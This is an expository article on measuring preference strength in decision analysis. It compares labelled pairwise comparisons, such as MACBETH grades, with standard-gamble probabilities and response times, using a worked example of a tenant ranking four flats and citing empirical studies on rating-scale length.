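# Measuring preference strength with labels: ordinal scales in pairwise comparison and numerical utility elicitation

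## Ordinal and cardinal preference, and the two ways of asking

Preference elicitation means questioning people to learn how they value the possible results of a decision. The person who answers is the decision maker, and each possible result is a consequence. Some decisions require only the order of the consequences, from best to worst. Others also require preference strength, which is how much better one consequence is than another for the decision maker when no risk is involved. Two common ways to measure preference strength are to ask the decision maker to pick a label, such as "slightly" or "much", from a fixed, ordered list, and to ask for a number, most often a probability.

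A tenant has to move and might end up in any of four flats. Flat A is ten minutes from her work and has a balcony. Flat B is next door to A and has no balcony. Flats C and D are both an hour from her work, and D is damp. She ranks them A, B, C, D, from best to worst.

### What a ranking leaves open

An ordinal utility function gives each consequence a number, with larger numbers for better consequences. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the tenant's ranking fits both 4, 3, 2 and 1 and 10, 3, 2 and 1. For a finite set of consequences, such a function exists whenever the decision maker can compare every pair and her comparisons never form a cycle. Ordinal utility has often been enough for economists. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, recount how Vilfredo Pareto and his successors rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on rankings alone in the early twentieth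 century and came to distrust any richer notion of utility.

An ordinal ranking can't always settle a choice that involves risk. Suppose the landlord offers the tenant either flat B today or a place in a ballot that gives her A or D with equal chances. She prefers A to B and B to D, but that ranking is consistent with either choice. Averaging the ordinal numbers doesn't settle it, because the result depends on which of several equally valid sets of numbers we use to represent the ranking. If flats A to D are numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1, the ballot averages 2.5, which is less than the 3 for flat B. If they are numbered 10, 3, 2 and 1, it averages 5.5, which is more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a similar reversal to show why averages of ordinal utilities have no meaning.

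To judge the ballot, the tenant has to weigh the improvement from D to B against the improvement from B to A. A cardinal utility function is one on which such differences can be compared. Given a cardinal scale u, the expected utility of a gamble g that yields consequence x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on is

EU(g) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and expected utility theory recommends the gamble for which this sum is largest. A scale that does this job is a risk utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a suitable u exists for anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a short list of conditions, though real people sometimes break them. If the tenant's utilities are 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.3 for C and 0 for D, the ballot has an expected utility of 0.5 and she should sign for B. If B stood at 0.4 instead, with the ranking unchanged, she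 should enter the ballot.

### The zero and the unit

A cardinal scale has no natural zero or unit, so it can be rescaled in the way that Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of the tenant's utilities by 50 and adding 20 puts the flats at 70, 60, 35 and 20. Every gamble's expected utility changes in the same way, because the probabilities add up to one, so no choice between gambles changes. The ratios between steps also stay the same, so the step from C to B is two and a half times the step from B to A on both scales.

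Other changes to the utilities can reverse a preference between a gamble and a certain outcome, even when they keep the order of the outcomes. Squaring the original utilities leaves A at 1 and D at 0 but moves B from 0.8 to 0.64. A ballot with a 70 per cent chance of A was worse than a certain B before the squaring and is better after it. Mathematicians therefore describe cardinal utility as unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that one may only multiply the utilities by a positive number and add any number. According to Moscati's *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (2013), economists arrived at this definition in discussions between 1909 and 1944.

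Two of the numbers are free, so an analyst can choose them for convenience, usually by giving the best consequence 1 and the worst 0. *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences* (Jansen, Blocher and colleagues, 2021) uses this convention to pick one representative from each family of utility functions that differ only in their zero point and unit. The convention leaves the decision maker's preferences unchanged, provided that she prefers the best consequence to the worst.

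A utility of 0 for flat D means only that D is the worst flat on the list, not that it is worthless to the tenant. Adding a fifth flat worse than D would change the utility of every flat except the best. An analyst also cannot use the scale to compare two people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can share every preference, including preferences between gambles, while one loves the top option and the other finds it merely the least bad.

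### A label or a probability

Both kinds of question aim past the ranking, but the tenant has to do quite different things to answer them.

| | Asking for a label | Asking for a number |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which is better, B or C, and is it slightly, clearly or much better?" | "You can have B for certain, or a gamble between A and D. At what chance of A would you give up B?" |
| Tenant's answer | "B, and much better" | "At 80 per cent" |
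| Form of the answer | A direction and a rank on an ordered list | A number between 0 and 1 |
| What she considers | Two consequences, no risk | Three consequences and a probability |

The numerical question is a standard gamble, a choice between a sure consequence and a gamble between a better and a worse one. Frank Ramsey proposed the idea in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern later built on it. If flat A has a utility of 1 and flat D has a utility of 0, a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise has an expected utility of p. If the tenant is indifferent between flat B and the gamble when p is 0.8, then B has a utility of 0.8. She answers 30 per cent to a second question about flat C, so C has a utility of 0.3, which completes the scale for all four flats. This method assumes that she evaluates gambles by their expected utility and that she can tell an 80 per cent chance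 from a 70 per cent one when she thinks about where to live.

The label question requires less from the tenant. Of the six pairs of flats, she says that A is slightly better than B, that C is clearly better than D, and that one flat is much better than the other in the remaining four pairs. These answers rank the strength of her preferences, with "much" above "clearly" and "clearly" above "slightly". They don't show that "much" is three times "slightly", or that two pairs with the same label differ by the same amount. Her labels give ordinal information about preference strength, just as her ranking gives ordinal information about the flats.

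Labelled comparison began in statistics. In 1952 Henry Scheffé published a method for analysing paired comparisons graded on a seven-point scale. In a 1958 experiment, 30 secretaries used a scale of this kind to compare five brands of typewriter ribbon, with answers ranging from strong preference for one ribbon to strong preference for the other. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reanalyses that experiment. Decision analysts took up labelled comparison later, first with Thomas Saaty's scale, which ties each verbal judgement to a number, and then with MACBETH. *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) describes the technique as requiring only qualitative judgements about differences of value.

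### Comparing differences

What connects labels to a cardinal scale is the difference comparison, a judgement that the step from one consequence to another is a greater improvement than some other step. When the tenant calls A slightly better than B and B much better than D, she has in effect judged the step from D to B greater than the step from B to A. Write v for her value function, a numerical scale of preference strength under certainty. Her judgement then means that v(B) − v(D) is greater than v(A) − v(B), and moving the terms around gives

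v(B) > ½v(A) + ½v(D).

The right-hand side has the form of the expected utility of an even ballot between A and D. If the tenant's scale of preference strength also serves as her risk utility, she should sign for flat B, a conclusion that follows from two labels but not from her ranking alone. The same algebra can be used in reverse to derive differences in utility from choices between even gambles. Baccelli and Mongin report that many economists after the war took differences derived this way to be differences in preference. The algebra alone does not justify that step, which remains in dispute.

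Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, shows that whenever one step contains another, the ranking of the consequences determines which step is greater. For example, the step from D to A must exceed the step from B to A, whatever the numbers. The ranking doesn't settle comparisons between steps that follow one another or partly overlap. Four flats allow six improvements and hence fifteen comparisons between improvements, of which the ranking settles nine. The tenant's labels differ in five of the remaining six. In the sixth, between C to A and D to B, she has labelled both steps "much". Both include the step from C to B, so the comparison depends on the remaining steps, B to A and D to C. She has labelled B to A below D to C, so the step from D to B is greater than the step from C to A.

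All fifteen comparisons are now settled, but they do not fix the utilities. The three single steps, from D to C, C to B and B to A, add up to 1. The last is the smallest, so it is less than one third, and the utility of flat B must be above two thirds. The utility of flat C must be below one half. Any utilities that keep the steps in the same order are compatible, meaning that they agree with every answer so far, and the tenant's 0.8 and 0.3 are only one such pair. If preference strength carries over to gambles, flat B beats a ballot with a 60 per cent chance of A, but the answers do not determine whether it beats a ballot with a 75 per cent chance.

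Adding more consequences narrows the range in which B can lie. Suppose the tenant could describe a flat halfway between D and A, so that the steps on either side of it were equal. That flat would stand at 0.5, a second flat halfway between it and A at 0.75, and a third halfway between the second and A at 0.875. If she prefers B to the second flat and the third flat to B, then B lies between 0.75 and 0.875, and each further halving cuts the interval in two. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved more generally that if the set of consequences is rich enough, with a midpoint between any two of them among other requirements, a consistent set of difference comparisons fixes a scale up to a positive linear transformation, without any gambles. They noted that six items would be too few to meet their conditions and that a larger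 number would presumably come closer.

Economists have long asked whether people can make such comparisons. Pareto remarked in 1909 that a consumer might know whether one change of goods satisfied her more than another, but he set the idea aside as too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange revived it in 1934, and Franz Alt soon gave it a sound mathematical basis. R. G. D. Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express such a comparison, so it rested on introspection or on asking people. Suppes and Winet answered with a proposed experiment in which a housewife who has a toaster and a waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she presumably values that improvement at least as much as the other. This inference requires that the value of each appliance to her not depend on which others she has. The method is also hard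 to apply to flats, since a tenant can live in only one. In such cases an analyst has to ask, and Suppes and Winet considered introspection acceptable where the subject called for it.

Asking someone to make every difference comparison directly would take too many questions. For ten consequences, Jansen and colleagues count 45 questions to establish the ranking and up to 4,950 to establish the order of the differences. The larger figure includes exchanges for something worse and exchanges of a thing for itself, but the 45 improvements alone still allow 990 comparisons. They instead propose asking only the 45 ranking questions and having the decision maker label each answer. The analyst then infers the difference comparisons from the labels.

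## The labelling procedure and what it recovers

An analyst who works from labels needs a way to record incomplete preferences. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) introduced one, called a preference system, in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*. It consists of a set of consequences and two relations, R1 and R2. R1 contains the pair (a, b) if the decision maker finds a at least as desirable as b. R2 ranks one pair in R1, (a, b), at least as high as another, (c, d), if she finds giving up b for a at least as desirable as giving up d for c.

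Either relation may be incomplete. A company that studies its customers, for example, sees only some of their choices. A person may also know some consequences much better than others. A tenant might be able to say how much better one familiar flat is than another. She might only be able to rank a flat she has seen once, and might be unable to compare a flat she has never visited with any other.

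A preference system is consistent if at least one utility function u satisfies u(a) ≥ u(b) for every pair in R1 and u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) for every comparison in R2, with equality exactly where the decision maker is indifferent. Such functions are called compatible utilities. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have a preference system but no compatible utilities. Unlike the theorem of Suppes and Winet, this definition doesn't require a rich set of consequences, so it can be applied to four flats, although many different scales will usually fit.

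### From labels to the two relations

In their later work on elicitation, Jansen and colleagues recover both relations by asking only about R1. Before the session, the analyst fixes a label set {n, c, 0, 1, …, r}, where r is the number of grades of preference strength. The decision maker then considers two consequences at a time and gives each ordered pair exactly one label.

| Label on (a, b) | What the decision maker means | Effect on R1 | Effect on R2 |
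|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to r | a is better than b, and the higher the label, the stronger the preference | Adds (a, b) | Ranks (a, b) above every pair in R1 with a lower number |
| 0 | a and b are equally good | Adds (a, b) and (b, a) | Ties (a, b) with every other pair labelled 0 |
| c | a is better than b, but she can't say how strongly | Adds (a, b) | None |
| n | a is not at least as good as b, because b is better or because she can't compare them | None | None |

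One answer labels a pair in both directions. If "moderate" is grade 3, a tenant who says that flat B is moderately better than flat C gives (B, C) the label 3 and (C, B) the label n. If she can't compare the flats, she gives the label n in both directions.

The relation R1 grows with each answer. To build R2, the analyst compares the labels of the pairs in R1, two pairs at a time. If (a, b) has a higher label than (c, d), the analyst records that the step from b to a is the greater improvement. If both labels are 0, the analyst records the two steps as equal. In every other case the analyst records nothing.

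Two pairs with the same positive label therefore stay unordered. Each label covers a range of strengths, so recording the pairs as tied would add information the tenant never gave.

### Four flats and six words

In lecture slides on MACBETH, Bana e Costa (2008) works through judgements about four options, A, B, C and D. The scale has six grades: very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme. These judgements can serve as the answers of a second tenant, who ranks the four flats in the same order as the first but minds the damp in flat D much more.

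| | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very weak (1) | moderate (3) | very strong (5) |
| B | | moderate (3) | strong (4) |
| C | | | strong (4) |

Her labels sort the six improvements into four groups. The improvement from D to A is the largest. The improvements from D to B and from D to C come next, both labelled strong, followed by those from C to A and from C to B, both labelled moderate. The improvement from B to A is the smallest. The labels order 13 of the 15 pairs of improvements and leave two tied.

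The ranking breaks both ties, since the step from C to A includes the step from C to B, and the step from D to B includes the step from D to C. The labelling rule doesn't add these two comparisons to R2, but every compatible utility function satisfies them, because u(A) > u(B) implies u(A) − u(C) > u(B) − u(C), and u(B) > u(C) implies u(B) − u(D) > u(C) − u(D). The second tenant's improvements, from largest to smallest, are D to A, D to B, D to C, C to A, C to B and B to A.

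The analyst has now learned more than the ranking. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, studies how to distribute goods among people who can rank improvements without putting numbers on them. By his count, utility scales on four consequences can produce 240 different strict orders of the improvements. Four consequences can be ranked in 24 ways, so each ranking is compatible with ten of these orders, and the second tenant's labels identify one of the ten. Those labels also place flat C more than halfway up the scale from D to A, whereas the first tenant's labels placed it below halfway.

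### How many questions the labels save

The figure of 4,950 difference comparisons for ten consequences overstates how many questions labels save, because nobody would need to ask them all. Of the 990 comparisons between improvements, the ranking alone determines the answers to 450. An analyst who chooses each question based on earlier answers needs far fewer than the remaining 540.

Gerasimou gives an algorithm that starts from a strict ranking and orders the improvements from the greatest down. The step from the worst consequence to the best must come first. Only two improvements can come second, the step from the worst to the second best and the step from the second worst to the best, so the analyst asks which is greater. Each later question offers only those improvements that could still be the greatest of the ones left. For n consequences the algorithm takes at most n(n − 1)/2 − 2 questions,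 which is 43 for ten. The second tenant would have to answer three:

- Is D to B or C to A the greater improvement?
- Is D to C or C to A the greater improvement?
- Is C to B or B to A the greater improvement?

For ten consequences, then, the fairer comparison is between 45 labelled answers and a ranking followed by up to 43 further questions. The further questions also give more information, because they produce a complete order of the improvements. Five grades spread evenly over the 45 improvements would put nine in each grade and leave 180 of the 990 comparisons tied, although the ranking would settle some of those.

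The labelled questions are easier, however. Some of Gerasimou's questions require the decision maker to pick the greatest of up to nine improvements, and even the simplest involve three or four consequences. A labelled question involves at most two, and the analyst has to ask many such questions anyway to establish the ranking. Gerasimou's algorithm also assumes that the decision maker can compare any two improvements and never finds them equal.

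An analyst can skip some of the labelled questions too. Bana e Costa says that m options need at least m − 1 judgements, for instance one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, and recommends a few more as a check. The second tenant's labels for neighbouring flats are very weak, moderate and strong. By adding steps together, the analyst can settle 14 of the 15 comparisons from these three labels and the ranking. The remaining comparison is whether the step from D to C is greater than the step from C to A, which the analyst can settle from her label for A over C.

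In general, though, the analyst can't work out a missing label from the others. Jansen and colleagues give the example of two consecutive steps that both have label 1. The combined step must have a label of at least 1, but its exact label is unknown because labels can't be added. The top label, r, is an exception. If either part of a longer step has label r, the whole step must too, so the analyst needn't ask about it.

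### When the labels match the true preferences

Jansen and colleagues distinguish the preference system the analyst builds from the decision maker's true one, and state the conditions under which the two agree. Under their Assumption 4, which concerns the direction of preference, the decision maker uses 0 exactly when she is indifferent, and n in both directions exactly when she can't compare two consequences. When she prefers one of them, she gives it a grade or a c over the other, and gives n in the reverse direction.

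Under Assumption 5, which concerns strength, a higher grade always goes to a greater improvement, and two pairs labelled 0 are equal. She uses c for at least one of two improvements exactly when she can't say which is greater. Unequal improvements can share a grade, since there may not be enough grades to separate them.

Under these two assumptions, the analyst obtains a correct part of the true preference system, though some true comparisons may be missing (the first part of their Proposition 4). This is because every entry in R1 comes from a label that Assumption 4 guarantees to be accurate, and every entry in R2 comes from two labels whose order Assumption 5 guarantees. If the true system is consistent, so is the part, because any utility function that fits the whole also fits the part. The result holds however many pairs the decision maker has labelled, so the analyst can stop once the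 answers are enough for the decision at hand.

Assumption 5 is more demanding than it looks, because the decision maker has to mean the same thing by "moderate" in her first answer and in her forty-fifth. Using each label in many comparisons saves effort, but it also multiplies errors. With ten consequences, each improvement's label is used in 44 comparisons with other improvements, so a single careless label can put many false entries into R2. A careless answer to a direct question about two improvements would make only that comparison wrong.

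The assumption also restricts which pairs of improvements a decision maker may be unable to compare. Suppose a tenant can compare two savings in travel time, or two reductions in damp, but can't compare a saving in travel time with a reduction in damp. For each mixed pair, she would have to label one of the improvements c. But an improvement labelled c is incomparable with all the others, including those of its own kind, so no set of labels describes her preferences truthfully. Label elicitation therefore can't fully recover the preference system that represents them.

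To recover the whole preference system, Jansen and colleagues also assume that a decision maker who gives the same grade to two unequal improvements has used every grade from 1 to r at least once (Assumption 6). With enough grades and a label for every pair, the labels then determine the entire true preference system (Proposition 4, second part).

The proof uses n² + 1 grades. There are only n² ordered pairs of consequences, counting each consequence paired with itself, so the decision maker can't use every grade. By Assumption 6, improvements that share a grade must then be equal. The analyst can therefore read a shared grade as a tie, which the basic rule doesn't permit. These ties, together with the strict comparisons given by different grades, make R2 complete.

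The proof uses 101 grades for ten consequences, but by the same reasoning 45 are enough. At most 45 of the hundred ordered pairs can have a positive grade, so if two of these pairs shared a grade, at least one of the 45 grades would be unused. That is still far too many grades for a list of words.

Six grades would be just enough for the second tenant's six improvements, but she doesn't satisfy Assumption 6, which treats the grades as ranks, because she chose her words for their ordinary meaning. She uses "moderate" twice and "strong" twice, and doesn't use "weak" or "extreme". To comply, she would have to call the step from D to A extreme and work down to very weak for the step from B to A. The step from C to B would then be weak, although she finds it moderate.

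### Labelling the ties again

Jansen and colleagues also propose a version that works with as few as two grades. After the first round, the analyst takes each group of pairs with the same grade and asks the decision maker to label them again using the whole scale. For the pairs labelled moderate, for example, the scale now runs from the smallest moderate improvement to the largest. The analyst repeats this within each new group. Relabelling stops in a group once it has no more pairs than there are grades, or once the decision maker leaves a grade unused.

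Each improvement has a history of labels, and the analyst orders these histories as a dictionary orders words. An improvement labelled 3 and then 5 is greater than one labelled 3 and then 2, and both are greater than any improvement first labelled 2. If two improvements have identical histories, the analyst records them as equal.

Their Proposition 5 states that this version recovers the true preference system if the decision maker satisfies Assumptions 4 to 6 afresh within every group, a requirement they call Assumption 7. With r grades it takes at most

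max{1, ⌈(n² − r)/(r − 1)⌉ + 1}

rounds, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. In the slowest case, the decision maker puts a single pair under each of r − 1 grades and all the rest under the remaining one, so each round removes only r − 1 pairs from the largest group. With ten consequences and five grades, (100 − 5)/4 is 23.75, which rounds up to 24, and one last round makes 25.

That bound is loose because it starts from all hundred ordered pairs, when at most 45 can have a positive grade. The same argument starting from 45 gives 11 rounds, but the decision maker would still give 275 labels in the slowest case. If she spread her labels as evenly as possible, she would need three rounds and 130 labels. Gerasimou's algorithm reaches a complete order with at most 43 questions after the ranking, so the repeated version is worth the extra answers only if relabelling is much easier than comparing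 improvements directly.

The repeated version also assumes that people can stretch the same words over a narrower range each time. In *Effect of prior stimulus information upon category ratings*, Tommasi (2003) describes earlier experiments on a similar task, rating physical stimuli, in which experience with one series could make it harder for people to adjust their scale to a new one. Telling them to construct a new scale reduced the influence of the first series but did not eliminate it.

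However, according to a theory of the psychologist Allen Parducci, raters tend to use all the categories equally often, which would help them spread their labels in each round. The same tendency also makes a label depend on the other items in the series. Tommasi (2001), in *Frequency effects in distributions of stimuli with or without standards*, gave some participants fixed standards to judge against and found that they still judged each stimulus relative to the previous ones. If the same is true of preferences, what a tenant means by "moderate" will depend on the flats she has just compared, which is a problem for Assumption 5 even in a single round. Both studies concern the intensity of stimuli, so they don't show how large either effect would be for preferences.

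Incomplete adjustment would be especially harmful here because of the stopping rule. If the decision maker looks at a group of moderate improvements and calls them all moderate again, relabelling stops because no other grade was used, and the analyst records the improvements as equal even if some of them differ. The basic version avoids this error because it leaves improvements with the same label unordered.

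The second tenant's answers would cause this failure in the first round. She did not use two of the grades, so the analyst would stop immediately and record the step from C to A as equal to the step from C to B. The steps can be equal only if A and B are equally good, but she prefers A, so no utility function would fit the result, even though her answers are sensible. The analyst can avoid the contradiction by first using the ranking to break ties, then asking her directly which improvement is greater in any ties that remain. For a group of two improvements, a second round of labels amounts to the same question.

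### Response time in place of labels

Jansen and colleagues also propose time elicitation, which uses no labels. The decision maker only says which of two consequences she prefers, and the analyst measures how long she takes. A quicker choice counts as a stronger preference, so the pair with the shorter time ranks higher in R2. Pairs between which she is indifferent get the longest time. They compare this to a jeweller, who can rank two very different gems by worth with the naked eye but needs special tools and more time when the gems are alike.

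If the times are accurate enough, the method gives more information than labels do, because two choices rarely take exactly the same time and so almost no ties remain. It then recovers the whole preference system from 45 ranking questions, provided that Assumption 1 holds. This assumption requires that one choice is faster than another if and only if the improvement is greater, that equal times mean equal improvements, and that only indifference produces the longest time.

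A shorter version skips the pairs that the ranking already implies and calculates their times. For this, Assumption 2 requires that the reciprocals of the times add up:

1/t(a, b) + 1/t(b, c) = 1/t(a, c).

If the tenant takes six seconds to choose A over B and three to choose B over C, she should take two to choose A over C. The reciprocals of the times then add up as differences in utility do (1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2). Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and the basic version doesn't need it.

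Experiments support the general idea that close choices take longer. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed four datasets on gambles, delayed payments and the division of money, and found in all four that people responded most slowly when they were close to indifference. In one experiment, 61 people first chose whether to accept an even gamble to win $12 or lose $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses, as measured by all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* found that people's response times and choices gave almost the same estimates of how they discount delayed payments.

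Assumption 1 requires the difference between any two response times to show correctly which preference is stronger, which is much more demanding than a correlation. Konovalov and Krajbich found that slow choices occurred almost only near indifference, but fast choices occurred at any strength of preference. A long pause is therefore more reliable evidence of a weak preference than a quick answer is of a strong one. They add that the complexity of the choice, the size of the stakes and practice also affect response times. Most of the choices they studied took one to three seconds, so the pattern may not carry over to slower decisions, such as where to live.

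The flats show that a quick choice can reflect a weak preference. A tenant can see at once that A is better than B because only A has a balcony, even if the balcony matters very little to her. Choosing between B and C may take her longer because there is more to think about, although the improvement is greater. Ranking the two improvements by response time would then give the wrong order, whereas her labels, "very weak" for the first and "moderate" for the second, give the right one.

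Some of the noise averages out over repeated choices. *Time Will Tell* (2018) gives conditions on the distribution of response times under which noisy choices reveal a person's preferences. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses the ratio of the average decision to the average response time, where a decision counts as 1 for one option and −1 for the other. If someone always chooses the first option, the ratio is one over her average time, the same reciprocal as in Assumption 2. If she sometimes chooses the second, the ratio falls towards zero. But these averages require many observations, and time elicitation records only one response time for each pair.

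Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) describe response times as often noisy and confounded. Their method, *ResponseRank*, is designed to learn preference strength from such signals. In their tests, it recovered differences in utility better than a standard model that learns from choices alone. Its advantage was largest when the simulated times followed preference strength exactly, and shrank as the times became noisier.

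An analyst who collects labels could still record response times as a check. In Konovalov and Krajbich's gambling data, people faced the same choices twice. They took a median of 2.36 seconds on choices they later reversed, against 1.4 seconds on those they repeated. If a tenant hesitates for a long time and then calls her preference very strong, the analyst has reason to ask her about that pair again.

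## Choosing how many labels to offer and how to word them

Before the session, the analyst has to decide how many grades of strength to offer, how to word them, and what the decision maker may say when no single grade fits. MACBETH has six grades, from very weak to extreme. Saaty's scale has four main words above "equal" (moderate, strong, very strong and extreme), with intermediate grades between them. Ahmed and Kilic (2022), in *A Basic Algorithm for Generating Individualized Numerical Scale (BAGINS)*, count 17 positions on the full version, with eight grades in each direction plus equality. Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2014), in *Beyond choice*, used four grades in an experiment on lotteries: slightly better, better, much better and very much better.

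### What more labels buy

Ten consequences give 45 improvements, and so 990 comparisons between two improvements. If three labels are used equally often, each covers 15 improvements, which form 105 pairs. Two improvements with the same label are tied, so 315 of the 990 comparisons are ties. As a rule of thumb, r labels used equally often leave slightly less than one comparison in r tied.

| Grades in each direction | Example | Comparisons left tied, out of 990 |
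|---|---|---|
| 3 | The first tenant's "slightly", "clearly" and "much" | 315 (32%) |
| 4 | Butler and colleagues; Saaty's main words | 231 (23%) |
| 6 | MACBETH | 147 (15%) |
| 8 | Saaty's full scale | 105 (11%) |
| 9 | | 90 (9%) |

The gains shrink quickly. Going from three labels to six settles 168 more comparisons, but going from six to nine settles only another 57.

Even a careful decision maker will rarely use the labels equally often, because small improvements outnumber large ones. Suppose the ten consequences are equally spaced from worst to best. Nine of the 45 improvements are then single steps, eight are double steps, and only one covers the whole distance. If she divides the range of strengths into three equal bands, "slightly" covers 24 improvements, "clearly" 15 and "much" six, and 396 pairs of improvements stay tied. (In this example, 120 of the ties are genuine, because improvements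 that span the same number of steps are equal.) If she instead uses "slightly" for one or two steps, "clearly" for three or four and "much" for anything longer, the labels cover 17, 13 and 15 improvements and leave 319 ties. The analyst can therefore reduce ties by choosing words that separate weak preferences finely and leave a wide range to the top label.

A short list of labels saves some questions because respondents choose the top label more often, and once a step gets that label, the analyst can skip the longer steps that contain it.

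### How many grades people can use

The arithmetic favours long lists only if people can use them reliably. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people had to identify single stimuli, such as tones, from sets of different sizes. As the sets grew, the information in people's answers rose and then levelled off at a limit Miller called the channel capacity. For tones, this limit was about 2.5 bits per judgement, equivalent to telling five or six tones apart without error. Labelling a preference is a similar task, since the decision maker has to place one improvement on a scale without another to compare it with. The paper's title has lent authority to seven-point scales ever since, but Miller suspected that the many sevens in psychology and elsewhere were only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

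In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000), 149 people, most of them students, rated the service in a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.86 to 0.89 for scales with two to four points, peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine points, and fell to 0.90 for the 0 to 100 scale. The differences between the five-point scale and the longer scales were not statistically significant. Respondents found the five-point scale easiest to use, but gave it 64 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings, compared with 76 for the ten-point scale. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points.

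That advice doesn't translate directly into a number of labels. Their scales ran from very poor to very good, with words only at the two ends, and each rating was of a single thing. A scale for comparing two things runs in both directions, so seven points give three grades in each direction and a midpoint. But if the tenant first says which flat is better and then picks a grade, she only has to consider one side of the scale, so six or seven grades may be no harder for her than a seven-point rating.

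Simulations in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) may explain why studies disagree about the best number. Each simulated answer was a true score plus a random error, sorted into a category. When the size of the error stayed the same, adding categories improved the match between answers and true scores until there were between five and ten, and then made little difference. When the error grew with the number of categories, the best number was seven, five or four, depending on how fast the error grew. Sun and colleagues assumed these growth rates and did not measure them. They also discuss contrary evidence from a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues, in which people reported their emotions six times a day. Answers on a slider correlated more strongly with measures of psychological problems than answers on a seven-point scale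 did.

Only one of these studies tested comparisons between two options. De Beuckelaer, Toonen and Davidov (2013) asked 122 Dutch students to compare every pair of five bottled water brands by dividing a fixed number of points between the two (*On the optimal number of scale points in graded paired comparisons*). Five points can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives three grades of preference in each direction. Seven, nine and eleven points give four, five and six grades. The students had made plain choices between the same brands about three weeks earlier.

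| Grades in each direction | Students who reversed at least one earlier choice | Students whose preferences formed a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 19% | 16% |
| 5 | 15% | 3% |
| 6 | 15% | 3% |

De Beuckelaer and colleagues conclude that nine points work as well as eleven, that seven are a reasonable compromise, and that five are too few. The figure of 60 per cent is hard to explain, because every student had to favour one brand in each pair however many points there were to divide. The groups were also small, with 25 to 33 students each. There is no sign in the results that six grades were too demanding for anyone. Most of this evidence is compatible with five or six grades, and with six, few ties remain for extra grades to remove.

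### A slider with four captions

Butler and colleagues tested whether people's stated preference strength follows real differences between options. They recruited 138 people at the University of East Anglia, randomly assigned them to two groups of 69, and gave each person 100 choices between two lotteries. At the end, each participant played out one randomly selected choice for money. Average earnings were £10.25.

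Participants dragged a button from the centre of a bar towards the lottery they preferred, moving it further for a stronger preference. Each side of the bar had 100 unmarked positions, and a caption changed every 25 positions, from "slightly better" to "better", "much better" and "very much better". Answers bunched just after positions 25 and 50, where the caption changed, so many people seem to have chosen a caption rather than a precise position. Butler and colleagues therefore converted the positions to four grades on each side, after averaging each participant's positions for any repeated pair.

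In some pairs, one lottery was obviously better. These pairs compared either a 15 per cent chance of £15 or a 35 per cent chance of £35 with an improved version, in which either the prize was £1 or £10 higher or the chance of winning was one or ten percentage points higher. People should state a stronger preference for the improved lottery when the improvement is ten times as large. Butler and colleagues report eight sets of such comparisons, and in all eight the grades shifted in the expected direction (significant at the 1 per cent level). Together, the sets contain 540 comparisons between the same person's grades for the smaller and larger improvements. The larger improvement got the higher grade in 283 of them (52 per cent), the same grade in 218 (40 per cent) and a lower grade in 39 (7 per cent).

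An analyst who builds a preference system from labels can tolerate the 218 ties, because the basic rule records nothing when two labels are the same. The 39 reversals are more serious, because the rule would record each of them as a true difference comparison. Reversals make up 12 per cent of the cases in which the grades differed, and still 11 per cent in the half of the sets where the layout of the lotteries on the screen made the improvement easy to see.

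As a precaution, an analyst can record a difference comparison only when the labels are at least two grades apart. If people use all the labels equally often, this rule still settles about 560 of the 990 comparisons with six labels, but only 225 with three. Extra labels therefore help even an analyst who distrusts one-grade differences, as long as the longer list doesn't make people much more careless.

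The two groups saw different lotteries, so Butler and colleagues could also compare answers between people. The next table shows how many of the 69 people in each group called the improved lottery only "slightly better", for each increase in average winnings. One group saw the gains of £0.15 and £1.50, and the other saw those of £0.35 and £3.50.

| Improvement and display | £0.15 | £0.35 | £1.50 | £3.50 |
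|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prize, easy to see | 39 | 32 | 15 | 7 |
| Higher chance, easy to see | 42 | 30 | 16 | 12 |
| Higher prize, harder to see | 40 | 32 | 21 | 8 |
| Higher chance, harder to see | 42 | 38 | 21 | 12 |

The count falls at every step in every row, even though neighbouring columns come from different people. A similar pattern appeared when participants chose between a sure £8 and a chance of £10. The sure sum was called much or very much better by 29 of 69 people when the chance was 65 per cent, and by 9 of 69 when it was 90 per cent. Of eight such comparisons between the groups, five were statistically significant.

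The grades also showed differences in preference strength that choices alone could not. In one pair of lotteries, 93 per cent of a group preferred the safer lottery, and in another pair 90 per cent did. But 44 of 68 people called the safer lottery much or very much better in the first pair, compared with 7 of 69 in the second.

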